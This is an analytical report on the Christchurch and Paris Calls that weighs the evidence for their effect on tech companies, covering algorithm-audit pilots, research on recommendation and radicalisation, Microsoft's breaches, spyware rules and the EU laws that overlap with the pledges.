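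OpenDP, whose software provided the differential privacy, says LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each showing the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Researchers examined how LinkedIn's algorithm distributed job postings across industries and compared LinkedIn with Dailymotion. The main numerical finding in OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* is that the top 10 per cent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 per cent of its recommendations. LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly.

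This succeeded as a test of the method. Outsiders got answers from real company data without copying the data or travelling to a secure site, and Beers and Toner say the arrangement avoided an extensive legal review. But the British government goes too far in claiming on its page that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. According to the same page, the software was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Researchers also have to trust the company to load complete data. Beers and Toner mention checks against deleted records only as a possible future feature.

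The pilots do not seem to have produced any findings about radicalisation. None of the analyses that OpenMined lists deals with extremist content. The data were also poorly suited to the subject, because they recorded what an algorithm showed people rather than what those people came to believe.

#### Where the project stands

OpenMined presented the project at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) describes a hope of expanding it into a global research network. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* mentions no new phase, and it is unclear whether one has begun. The Call's foundation still works on the subject. In an interview for The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, one of its advisers lists "platform design and algorithms" among the foundation's programmes.

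Reddit also began a trial of the software to give researchers access to its data. OpenMined worked with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on a version that keeps the researcher's data secret too. They tested it on GPT-2, an old public model, with public biology questions, so the test did not yet involve anything secret.

The Call was also supposed to start a conversation about algorithms, which has gone less well. According to GZERO Media's *Loneliness, youth, and the rise of online radicalization* (2026), Ash, who runs the Call's foundation, said at the 2026 Paris Peace Forum that governments and technology firms had still not had a deep conversation about how recommendation algorithms work. This admission is significant because he has every reason to present the foundation's work favourably.

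### Do recommendations lead people to extremist content?

Outside researchers have tried to find out without the companies' help. Knott and colleagues reviewed these studies in 2022 and found that the results conflicted. More research has followed, so the review is a guide to the methods and their limits rather than to the latest evidence.

Two studies of YouTube reached opposite conclusions. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) sorted political channels by how extreme they were, then used automated accounts to follow recommended links between them. Accounts that started in the mildest of three right-wing groups easily reached the second, and some that started in the second reached the "alt-right". Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) used YouTube's public data on 800 political and cultural channels and found that recommendations tended to lead away from extreme channels. Neither study shows what YouTube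 recommended to real people, because the automated accounts had hardly any viewing history and the public data described recommendations to an anonymous user with none.

Other researchers have recorded what volunteers do online. Brown and colleagues (2022) found that YouTube led American users into "mild echo chambers", while Scharkow and colleagues (2020) found that Germans who used social media saw more varied news. Such studies follow real people, but people drawn to extremism may be the least likely to volunteer.

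The closest thing to an experiment on radicalisation is Wolfowicz and colleagues (2021), which recruited young adults in East Jerusalem who were new to Twitter and randomly divided them into two groups for four months. One group gave Twitter information about their existing contacts when they joined, and the other withheld it, so the algorithm had less data about them. There was no overall difference in radicalisation between the groups. In the group that gave the information, users with outward-looking social networks seem to have fared worse relative to those with inward-looking ones, and the pattern reversed in the other group. The sample was small, and differences that appear only in subgroups are often due to chance, so this is weak evidence that the algorithm mattered.

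Twitter's own study has by far the strongest design. When the company introduced its algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared more than 11 million of these users with over 46 million who had the algorithm. The algorithm amplified every category of political content they examined, in every country. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* reports that it favoured right-wing parties in six countries, but not in Germany. This is good evidence that an algorithm can greatly change what people see. But the study covered ordinary politics, and it measured what appeared in people's feeds without measuring whether their views changed.

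More recent outside tests have the same problems as earlier ones. JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says* reports on a test by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group. The group ran two accounts for 45 minutes a day over three days, interacting only with self-improvement videos. It classed as antisemitic 32 per cent of the 59 videos shown to one account and 24 per cent of the 71 shown to the other. The figures are worrying, but they cover only two accounts and rely on the group's own classification. Some of the videos appeared in the first session, before the accounts had much history, so the test is better evidence that Instagram recommended antisemitic content than that it gradually steered users towards it. Antisemitic content is also a much broader category than TVEC.

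Recommendations probably change which political content people see, and it is plausible that they lead some users to more extreme channels. It is unproven whether they make people more likely to support or commit violence.

Outsiders still can't measure how many real users an algorithm has led to terrorist and violent extremist content, or how many of them would have found it anyway. They also can't tell whether a company's changes to its algorithm worked, because they can't compare the old and new versions on similar groups of users. A company could answer both questions with an A/B test, but it would see only what people did on its own platform. Attacks are also so rare that no such test is likely to detect an effect on violence.

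### Did access have to come first?

Campbell (2022), in *Gordon Campbell on how the Christchurch Call serves Big Tech*, argued that the project would mainly benefit the companies, which could use its findings on radicalisation to draw users towards content that carries advertising. The findings might also help Google in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a lawsuit over the alleged role of its algorithms in the 2015 Paris attacks. Campbell also argued that the Call gave companies under pressure a chance to look like good citizens.

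The commercial argument is weak because companies already run far larger experiments on their users than four outside researchers could. Microsoft did have a business interest in the software itself, since Knott and colleagues note that it mentioned possible uses on LinkedIn and its Azure cloud service. The legal argument is also weak, because the US Supreme Court decided the case in May 2023, six months before the first phase ended. Campbell's point about reputation is stronger. Microsoft called for "greater transparency from industry" in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022), and it could take credit for supporting transparency before facing any difficult questions.

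The organisers' announcement said that the first project "won't tell us all we need to know" but would help researchers get the data to find out, and they never claimed that it would explain radicalisation. They argued that existing ways of giving researchers access were slow and expensive, and usually limited each study to one platform. *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*, by the non-profit OpenMined, added that society should not rely on tools like the project's until someone had tested them in realistic conditions. Starting with less sensitive questions was sensible, because a privacy failure involving data on who watched extremist videos could have ended the project.

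Knott and colleagues supported the new software but objected to waiting for it. Twitter had already published the kind of study they wanted without using the software, and they thought early pilots could inform laws that governments were then writing. They were right to object, because a company willing to run the test itself could have published the totals in 2022 without giving outsiders access to its data.

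Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, told AlgorithmWatch that even with full access it was not yet clear how an audit would work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) similarly found that the audits EU law now requires lacked methods for assessing complex algorithms. Researchers therefore need practice on real systems as well as permission to study them, and the pilots gave a few researchers some of that practice.

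The more serious obstacle is that in every pilot the company could refuse any question, and the software does not prevent this. Beers and Toner, who strongly support the method, conclude that legislation may have to require companies to accept important research they would rather decline. They point to a proposed American law under which the National Science Foundation would vet projects and platforms would have to provide the data.

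## What did companies do under the Paris Call?

Under the Paris Call, companies mainly ran workshops and wrote guidance. Examples of companies making a product safer or giving up an operation because they had endorsed the Call are much harder to find. Companies in the Christchurch Call could work through GIFCT, whose database and incident procedure leave some public record. The Paris Call had no such body, so most of the evidence comes from the supporters' own accounts.

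### What can be traced to the Call?

The Paris Call website gives examples of supporters' work under each principle, but several of them describe work that would have happened without the Call. The European Emergency Number Association formed its cybersecurity group after the WannaCry attack of 2017, before the Call existed. The website lists Nameshield, a French company, as a protector of the internet's public core because it sells a resilient domain name service. It lists YesWeHack under the principle on malicious tools. YesWeHack's business is running programmes that pay people to report software flaws, which helps find them before attackers do.

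The origins of the principles make it even harder to trace companies' actions to the Call. Jordan (2018), in *Atlantic Council supports Paris call on securing cyberspace*, explained that the Call collected principles from earlier documents, including the UN experts' norms of 2015, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and Siemens' Charter of Trust. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace said in *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018) that the text also contains six norms it had proposed. A company that refrains from hacking back may therefore be following the Call, the Tech Accord or the criminal law, which in many countries already prohibits unauthorised access.

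The clearest cases of companies acting under the Paris Call are projects that began after November 2018 and whose organisers said they were carrying out a specific principle. These include the Call's working groups and election workshops, and two 2020 publications that the Cybersecurity Tech Accord linked to the principles on cyber hygiene and hacking back. The Accord's members had their own reasons to write those publications, however.

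### The six working groups

The French government announced six working groups in November 2020, and they worked through 2021. Paris Call Working Group 3's *Advancing the UN negotiations with a strong multistakeholder approach* (2021) lists their tasks. Four groups published reports that year. The other two, on recruitment and on emerging countries, do not seem to have published any, and it is unclear who led them.

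| Group | Task | Leaders | Product | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recruit supporters | Unclear | None apparent | The list of supporters barely grew |
| 2 | Engage emerging countries | Unclear | None apparent | None apparent |
| 3 | Open UN cyber talks to companies and others | Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Study with seven recommendations | Later UN rules met some of its aims |
| 4 | Advance cyber norms | Microsoft, F-Secure, University of Florence | Recommendations on all nine principles | None apparent |
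| 5 | Build a stability index | CyberPeace Institute, GEODE, Hague Centre for Strategic Studies | A method for an index | None apparent |
| 6 | Give supporters practical tools | Kaspersky, Cigref, with support from GEODE | Matrix of supply-chain measures | None apparent |

The number of supporters is a rough measure of recruitment. The German Marshall Fund counted 1,174 supporters in February 2021, including 688 companies. By November the total had risen about 3 per cent to 1,211, including 706 companies.

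The group on cyber norms covered the widest range of topics. Its report, published on the Paris Call website, cites a survey by Microsoft and the consultancy KPMG that found existing norms "fuzzy". Participants suggested that states might review one another's compliance, and that an index might rate the social responsibility of companies selling intrusion tools. They also thought companies that handle reports of software flaws badly might eventually need to face penalties, since firms had taken data protection more seriously once they faced large fines under European law. This view is notable because technology companies partly led the group, and it implies that voluntary promises may not be enough.

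The report barely covers who would carry these ideas out. It was also hastily finished, and a passage on intellectual property still includes an editing request that begins "Grateful if you could make the following tweak".

No company helped lead the group on the stability index. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit, worked with two research centres. Their report set out a method for judging how legal, technical and other measures contribute to stability in cyberspace. GEODE's *Cyberstability Index Final Report* (2021) lists a lack of accessible data as one of the main difficulties. A working index might have shown whether the Call's supporters behaved differently from others. Companies hold much of the missing data on attacks, but the Call did not require them to share it.

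### Advice on election interference

Microsoft, the Canadian government and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, led the most complete project under the Paris Call, on the principle about foreign interference in elections. In 2020 they held six workshops with officials, companies and civil society. They published the advice they had collected on 14 April 2021, which the Alliance announced in *The Government of Canada, Microsoft and ASD issue Multi-Stakeholder Insights* (2021).

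The workshops covered sharing information, defining interference, voting in a pandemic, disinformation, protecting election systems and preparing citizens. The Government of Canada's *Multi-Stakeholder insights* recommends that election officials, intelligence services and companies choose contacts early and rehearse their response together. It describes a group that Finland's justice ministry appointed in March 2020 to work both during and between elections. It also describes the American response to an Iranian operation in 2020, in which the attackers impersonated a far-right group to intimidate voters. US officials publicly blamed Iran within 27 hours.

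Companies received advice too. The Government of Canada's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* summarises a suggestion that social media platforms share data with experts and let outsiders review their efforts to counter disinformation. Participants also wanted users to hear about attempted break-ins as well as successful ones. They recommended encrypted and paper backups for voting systems, and audits that check a sample of ballots to confirm who won.

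The workshop on definitions filled a gap in the Call, which does not distinguish legitimate influence from interference. Participants proposed looking for coercion, deception and an intention to damage democratic institutions. Under this test, a foreign ambassador who openly criticises a party's policy would probably not be interfering, but a government that secretly runs accounts posing as local voters would be.

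None of this committed Microsoft to anything new. According to the introduction, the advice came from the workshops and "not necessarily" from the three organisations that published it. Microsoft was also working on election security before these workshops. It started protecting political campaigns' email accounts in August 2018, before the Call.

There is little evidence that the guide was used. In the German Marshall Fund's *Canadian Parliamentary Testimony*, a representative of the Alliance told a parliamentary committee that it was "being put to good use around the world". The evidence for this was anecdotal reports from American officials that they gave the guide to governments in the Global South. This is some evidence that the officials found it helpful, but it doesn't show that any election authority changed its procedures, and the witness named none that had. Still, a free collection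 of other countries' experience is most valuable to small states with few specialists, which the officials seem to have had in mind.

### Who should secure the supply chain?

A software supply chain includes everyone who writes, assembles or distributes the code a customer runs. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, attackers hid malicious code in a routine update to network software, and the update reached roughly 18,000 customers. Those customers had followed standard advice by installing it, and the supplier was far better placed than they were to protect it.

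Kaspersky and Cigref led the working group on this problem, which had more than thirty members. According to Kaspersky (2021), they built on a report that the OECD published that February and produced a matrix showing what regulators, international bodies, suppliers and customers should each do. The matrix was a sensible response to the Call, which asks everyone to strengthen security but does not say who should do what. The group also wanted governments to align their rules and give companies stronger incentives to make secure products. Kaspersky described the matrix as a set of steps that organisations could take immediately, but it did not name any that had taken them.

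The German Marshall Fund had recommended in March 2021 that this group monitor how many supporters used its tools. This would have taken little effort, and even a low figure would have been informative.

Kaspersky's own case shows the limits of such guidance. It had moved some data processing to Switzerland and opened centres where outsiders could inspect its source code, which the Call's website presents as contributing to security. The American government still banned the sale of Kaspersky's software in the United States in June 2024, citing the risk that Russia could use its authority over the company. Inspecting the code could reveal a hidden flaw, but Kaspersky would still be subject to Russian law.

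### Microsoft as a test case

Microsoft is the fairest company to test against the Call's principle on product security. It helped create the Call, led two of its projects and has far more money for security than most supporters. Attackers also target it constantly, so a breach alone does not show that it broke its promise.

In May and June 2023, hackers whom American investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel of officials and private experts, reported a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate.

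The attack depended on a signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a piece of data that confirms the user's identity, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge a token and open a mailbox without knowing the password. According to the Board, several things went wrong:

- The hackers had a key from 2016 that Microsoft should already have retired.
- Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage in 2021, without introducing an automatic system or an alert for old keys.
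- The key was for consumer accounts, but a software flaw meant that it also worked for the email of governments and businesses.
- The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that came with a more expensive subscription.

The Board also criticised what Microsoft told the public. In September 2023 the company published a post with its theory of how the hackers had obtained the key. It later concluded that it had no evidence for the central part of that theory, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. How the hackers got the key was still unknown when the Board reported.

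A second breach is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own advice. In late 2023, Russian state hackers entered an old Microsoft test account by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They then read senior executives' email. The test account did not use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Two years earlier, the working group that Microsoft helped lead had recommended multi-factor authentication and named password spraying as an attack it helps prevent.

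Microsoft's response was substantial. In May 2024 it expanded the Secure Future Initiative it had announced in November 2023, told staff to put security ahead of new features, and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. That June, Brad Smith appeared before a congressional committee and accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. Microsoft also made more security logs available at no extra charge, and later reported that it stored its signing keys in special hardware and replaced them automatically. Some of these claims are hard for outsiders to check, and the Board cannot follow them up because the American government dismissed its members in January 2025.

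The hacked customers, Congress and the Board pushed for these changes. Nothing suggests that the Paris Call contributed, and it had no procedure for asking a supporter to explain a breach. The Board, by contrast, had a mandate to investigate a particular failure and publish its findings. It is also unclear whether Microsoft broke the principle, since a promise to "strengthen" security sets no minimum.

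Microsoft has done better at handling the end of a product's life. It announced years in advance that free security updates for Windows 10 would stop on 14 October 2025. Many people were still using the system then. Microsoft offered consumers another year of updates, for a fee or on certain other conditions, and dropped the fee in most of Europe after consumer groups complained. Publishing such dates is good practice, but Microsoft was already doing it before the Call.

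European law now goes further than the Call did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, will require makers of most digital products to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. France had said at the Call's launch that it would work through international organisations to propose rules on manufacturers' responsibilities, so the Call belongs to the same policy effort, but that is not enough to credit it with the law.

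### Has any supporter hacked back?

No supporter appears to have said publicly that it hacked back after joining the Call, or that it stopped hacking back because of the Call. This is only weak evidence that companies obey the principle, because a company that said it had broken into an attacker's computer would usually be admitting to a crime.

The best-known case of a company hacking back predates the Call. After Chinese hackers attacked Google in 2009, the New York Times reported that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan they suspected was the source. Google endorsed the Call in 2018, but we can't conclude from one reported incident nine years earlier that its conduct changed.

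Operations against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, come closer to hacking back. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an American court order to disable servers behind Trickbot, a botnet used to spread ransomware. The Tech Accord's definition of hacking back requires unauthorised access, so an operation under a court order falls outside it. The Call's working group on norms later recommended that companies take down botnets only in coordination with government bodies and under their leadership. Microsoft had the court's permission but brought the case itself, so whether the Trickbot operation met that standard depends on what counts as leadership.

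Supporters did contribute to the debate over whether to legalise hacking back. Members of Congress had proposed letting American companies pursue attackers into other networks. In a 2020 guide for policymakers, the Tech Accord explained why this was a bad idea, and the working group agreed. The group's best argument was that attackers often route their operations through innocent people's computers, so a company that retaliated could end up attacking a hospital whose server a criminal had taken over. Industries rarely argue against getting a new power, and some companies might have found this one useful.

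### Spyware and the Pall Mall Process

The principle on malicious tools covers software such as Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner noticing. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus to governments. Several large companies acted against the market for such software after 2018. WhatsApp, part of Facebook, sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 devices. Microsoft and Google supported the case in a court filing the next year. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later reduced the amount drastically but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

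The Paris Call's working group recommended supporting lawsuits of this kind. But WhatsApp was defending its own users and reputation and would very likely have sued without the Call. The case is better evidence that a company will try to enforce a cyber norm when its own product is under attack than that the Call influenced what companies did.

In late 2023 the Paris Peace Forum (2023), which hosts the Call's secretariat, told a UN working group that the Call planned a group on cyber mercenaries and commercial spyware. In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London to deal with the same market. Governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society took part. The Paris Call probably contributed to the Process, since France convened both and many of the same participants were invited. But spyware scandals had already made the subject urgent, and the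 United States was already restricting NSO and leading a separate coalition of governments.

The Pall Mall Process produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, which more than twenty states supported at first. It is voluntary, but much more specific than the Call's promise to "develop ways" of preventing the spread of malicious tools. States agree to control exports of intrusion tools, set rules for their own use of them, supervise that use and consider a seller's record before buying. Governments are the main customers for commercial spyware, so rules about what they buy could affect sellers that would never join a voluntary pledge. Israel, NSO's home country, was not among the first supporters.

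The code also addresses conduct that the Paris Call did not. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2023 that authorities in Hungary and Poland, both supporters of the Call, had used Pegasus spyware against critics and political opponents. The Call's principle concerns the spread of such tools rather than every use of them, so the two governments could dispute that they had broken it. The Call had no process for hearing such a dispute, and both countries remained on its list of supporters.

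### No reports to file

Supporters of the Paris Call never had to file a plan, a progress report or evidence of what they had done. The German Marshall Fund wrote in 2021 that compliance was voluntary and unmonitored, and that the Call had no way to press supporters to follow its principles. Microsoft was a partner in that publication, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of voluntary pledges.

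The brief expressed doubt that enforcement would work, for technical and political reasons. It instead recommended a central office, in the French foreign ministry or at a non-profit, that would first collect information about supporters' projects and might later assess their compliance. The Paris Peace Forum became the secretariat, but there is no sign that it assessed compliance. In June 2022 the Forum held a meeting in Lille to review the Call's impact. Afterwards, in the Forum's *Paris Call Meeting at the International Cybersecurity Forum* (2022), the organisers were still asking how to achieve "actual implementation" of the principles, more than three years after hundreds of companies had endorsed them.

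The Paris Call still exists but shows little sign of activity. In April 2025, the latest news on its home page was that the United States and the EU had joined in November 2021. It is unclear whether any working group is active in 2026. Supporters can work on the principles without using the Call's name, and the Pall Mall Process suggests that France has moved at least part of the effort elsewhere.

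### Did companies gain a place in the UN talks?

Critics can fairly say that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Its defenders can answer that it was never meant to have any, and that its purpose was to give companies a place in discussions of cyber norms, which states had treated as their own business. At the launch, the French government was more cautious about companies' role. It wanted them to help protect cyberspace, but its Foreign Ministry insisted that states "must remain at the forefront" on international peace and security.

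The Tech Accord's working group proposed rules for outsiders' participation in the UN cyber talks. More than 80 participants attended its workshops, and its study compared nine UN processes. Four of them, on subjects such as small arms and autonomous weapons, let outsiders take part directly. Three held consultations, and two had advisory bodies. According to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call*, the group concluded that outsiders' participation in the cyber talks should be structured, regular and systematic. It asked for inclusive accreditation and for states to share information in time for others to respond. It also supported a French-led plan to replace temporary working groups with a permanent UN programme.

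The UN working group that ran from 2021 to 2025 held regular sessions with companies and civil society. The Paris Peace Forum presented the Call at these sessions as a coalition working on better norms and on helping countries build their defences (Paris Peace Forum, 2022). The Forum spoke again in July 2023 and thanked the chair for his efforts to include outsiders. In July 2025 the states agreed on a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, to start work in 2026.

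The Call deserves little of the credit. France and about forty other countries had proposed a permanent programme in October 2020, before the Call's working groups started. The UN had also begun consulting companies earlier. A working group proposed in 2018 by Russia, which never joined the Call, had a mandate to meet businesses, non-profits and academics.

Companies also gained less than the Tech Accord had wanted. Under rules that states adopted in 2022, any single state could block an organisation from taking part if it lacked formal consultative status at the UN. Russia soon blocked more than two dozen organisations, and Ukraine blocked several Russian ones. States kept the right to object under the Global Mechanism. Companies that are admitted may speak at set times, but only states negotiate and make decisions.

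Companies and civil society had better access to the negotiations on the UN cybercrime treaty, but this gave them little influence over the outcome. The Tech Accord warned that the draft could expose security researchers to prosecution and give governments too much access to data. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024 with those objections largely unmet. At the Pall Mall Process, by contrast, Britain and France could invite whichever companies they wanted, and Russia could not veto their choices.

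## Did the Calls change what companies did, and did the promises last?

A company complies with a pledge when it does what it promised. Additionality is what the company does that it would not have done without the pledge, and compliance alone does not show it. If a company has already decided to publish a transparency report in June and joins a pledge in May to publish one, it complies fully even though the pledge changed nothing. A company can also fall short of a promise and still do more than it would have done otherwise.

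Politicians often ignore this distinction. Luxon credited the Christchurch Call with having "curtailed violent extremism online" in his 2024 joint statement with Macron launching the Call's foundation. He would have needed an estimate of how much violent extremism there would have been online without the Call to know that.

The strongest evidence that the Calls changed what companies did is GIFCT's reorganisation, which no law required. The evidence is much weaker for the removal of terrorist content, because governments and advertisers were already demanding that.

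### What else was pushing the companies?

The large platforms had been under pressure over terrorist content for years. In March 2017, big brands pulled their ads from YouTube after The Times of London found the ads running alongside extremist videos. That June, Google announced tougher measures against such videos, and about a week later Google and three other companies announced GIFCT. From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish regular reports.

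The Christchurch Call summit probably gave Facebook a deadline for a change it was already considering. Facebook announced its "one strike" rule for live video the day before the summit. But at the end of March 2019, Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, had written to New Zealanders that the company was exploring limits on who could broadcast live, based partly on earlier violations. New Zealand and France did not announce the summit until 24 April.

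The table lists the main company actions alongside the other pressures. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the Calls.

| Company action | Plans already under way | Advertisers | Public anger | Law | What the pledge probably added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's one-strike rule, May 2019 | Yes | Campaign in New Zealand | Strong | Australian law in force | A deadline |
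| GIFCT's independence, 2019 | GIFCT existed as a consortium | Little | Strong | None required it | A good deal |
| Crisis protocol, 2019 | Partly; the EU was preparing its own | Little | Strong | None required a shared one | Speed, and links to governments |
| Lone attackers' footage in the hash database, 2019 | Unclear | Little | Strong | Australian law covered such footage | Unclear |
| Transparency reports | Yes, at the largest platforms | Some | Some | German law, later EU law | Little, except perhaps at small platforms |
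| Algorithm pilots, 2022–23 | No | Little | Some | EU law on data access coming | The pilots, but no known change to an algorithm |
| Paris Call guides and workshops, 2020–21 | Partly | None | Little | None required them | The documents, but little visible change in products |

New Zealand's foreign ministry calls the Christchurch Call "the driving impetus" for GIFCT's reform, while GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) gives the attack itself as the reason its founders saw a greater need to act together. Both accounts can be right. The attack explains why the companies wanted to do more, but not why they chose an independent organisation or announced it at a Christchurch Call meeting. The ministry has an interest in crediting its own government's project, but the timing and the companies' promise in May to work through GIFCT support its account.

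### The laws that cover the same ground

Three laws matter most for judging the Christchurch Call. One was in force before the summit, another had already been formally proposed, and the EU proposed the third and broadest a year and a half after it.

#### Australia's law on abhorrent violent material

Australia's parliament passed the Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material Act on 4 April 2019, one day after the government introduced it. The Act took effect on 6 April, less than six weeks before the Paris summit. It covers recordings and live streams of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and kidnapping, but only if the perpetrator or an accomplice made them.

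Platforms and hosting companies must remove such material "expeditiously" if people in Australia can reach it. A company that recklessly fails to do so faces a fine of up to A$10.5 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is greater. An individual faces up to three years in prison. Companies must also tell the federal police within a reasonable time of learning about material that shows such violence in Australia. Exceptions include news reporting in the public interest, research and court proceedings.

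The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can notify a company that a particular item is available on its service. If the company is later prosecuted, the court presumes that it was reckless from the time of the notice unless it presents evidence to the contrary. The Act sets no number of hours, so "expeditiously" is about as vague as the Call's "immediate", but a court can decide what "expeditiously" means and punish a company that was too slow.

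#### The EU's one-hour rule

The European Commission proposed its regulation on terrorist content in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attack. The EU adopted it in April 2021, and it has applied since 7 June 2022.

1. An authority in any EU country finds terrorist content and sends a removal order to the company that hosts it. If the company has never had an order from that authority, the authority must explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand, except in an emergency.
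2. The company has one hour from receiving the order to remove the content or block it throughout the EU.
3. It keeps a copy for six months, in case a court or investigator needs it or the removal turns out to be wrong.
4. It tells the user about the removal, unless the authority requires secrecy for an investigation. The user and the company can both challenge the order in court.

Companies that persistently miss the deadline face fines of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Platforms that authorities classify as exposed to terrorist content must also take preventive measures, but they can choose which ones and do not have to use automated filters. The regulation applies to small hosts as well as large ones.

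The regulation fills two of the gaps in the Call. It defines terrorist content by reference to existing EU criminal law, with exceptions for journalism, education, art and research, and it specifies when the deadline for removal begins. But the deadline begins only when an authority sends an order. The rule would not have stopped the Christchurch broadcast, which lasted about 17 minutes, and it doesn't help with copies that no official has found. By the end of 2023 the Commission knew of at least 349 removal orders. Facebook alone dealt with about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in a day, so companies must still be removing most terrorist content under their own rules.

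#### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020, covers all kinds of illegal content. Its duties have applied to the largest platforms since late August 2023 and to other online services since February 2024. Platforms must let users report illegal content, give reasons when they remove a post, and hear appeals. They must also publish reports on their moderation and explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Small companies are exempt from some of these duties.

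Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the risks that their services create, including through their recommendation algorithms, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must pay for an independent audit, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and give vetted researchers access to data. Detailed rules for that access took effect in October 2025. The Commission can fine platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

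In the Christchurch Call, companies promised to offer appeals, publish reports and review their algorithms. The law in Europe now requires large platforms to do all three, so what they do there today is almost no evidence of the pledge's effect.

New Zealand's own officials expected the two to merge to some extent. *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), a cabinet paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), suggested that regulators might accept the Call's protocols and tools as a way for platforms to reduce risk under the Act. That would make the Call more useful but its separate effect harder to identify. The paper also noted that new regulation was taking up significant resources among the Call's participants, so companies may have had less time for voluntary work.

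### What comparison would isolate the pledge's effect?

The most informative study would compare supporters with similar companies that stayed out, before and after May 2019. Suppose the time a known attack video typically stayed up fell from 10 hours in 2018 to 3 hours in 2021 on platforms that joined, and from 12 hours to 6 hours on similar platforms that did not. Supporters improved by 7 hours and the others by 6. The others' improvement is roughly what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the pledge is a reduction of 1 hour.

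Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that, without the pledge, both groups would have improved by the same amount. There are good reasons to doubt that here:

- Companies chose whether to join. Those that did may already have been planning to do more.
- The supporters include most of the largest platforms, which also face the heaviest duties under EU law. After 2023 the comparison would partly measure the law.
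- Some companies outside the Call use GIFCT's database. If the Call improved GIFCT, it helped them too, and the comparison would understate its effect.
- Nobody seems to have measured removal times in the same way across platforms before 2019.

Companies that joined later offer a better way to separate the effect of joining from the effect of the main laws. Discord and Vimeo joined in November 2023, so researchers could track each one for a year before and after that date, alongside a similar service that did not join. The sample would be small, but the joining dates differ from those of the main laws. A simpler check is to look at promises that no law yet enforced. From 2019 to 2023, the promise to review algorithms was one of these, and it produced talks and a pilot but no publicly known change to an algorithm. This suggests the pledge was weak when no law enforced it.

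Existing assessments mostly cover what supporters did. About eighteen months after the Christchurch Call launched, its two founding governments held a community consultation on how supporters had carried out their commitments. Such consultations collect supporters' accounts of their own actions and have no comparison group.

The Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023) tried to assess how the commitments had shaped supporters' approaches. Its pilot covered six governments and four companies: Google (with YouTube), Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. According to Crump's account of the published findings, evidence of implementation "beyond declarations of intent" was hard to find. Supporters rarely identified any of their work as a response to the Call, which made its impact difficult to measure.

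The missing labels are mild evidence that the Call was seldom the main reason for what companies did, since companies usually like to take credit for keeping a promise. They don't show that the Call had no effect, because a company can act on a pledge without labelling the result. All ten companies were supporters of the Call, so the pilot could not show how they differed from companies outside it.

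Data from a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, allow a rough comparison at one point in time. The Commissioner required six services to explain how they had dealt with terrorist and violent extremist content between April 2023 and February 2024. Capital Brief's *eSafety report shows serious gaps in how tech firms tackle harmful content* reports that Reddit took 1.3 days to respond to users' reports of such content, while Meta's Threads took 2.5 days. Meta was a founding supporter of the Christchurch Call and Reddit was not, so a supporter's service can be slower than an outsider's. But the comparison is weak evidence of the pledge's effect, because Threads only launched in July 2023 and nobody has matching figures from before the Call.

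The same article reports that Google used hash-matching only to find exact copies, although tools existed that could recognise altered versions. Google may catch edited videos in other ways. Still, the Christchurch video had shown in 2019 how quickly people produce altered copies, and Google had promised to invest in detection technology.

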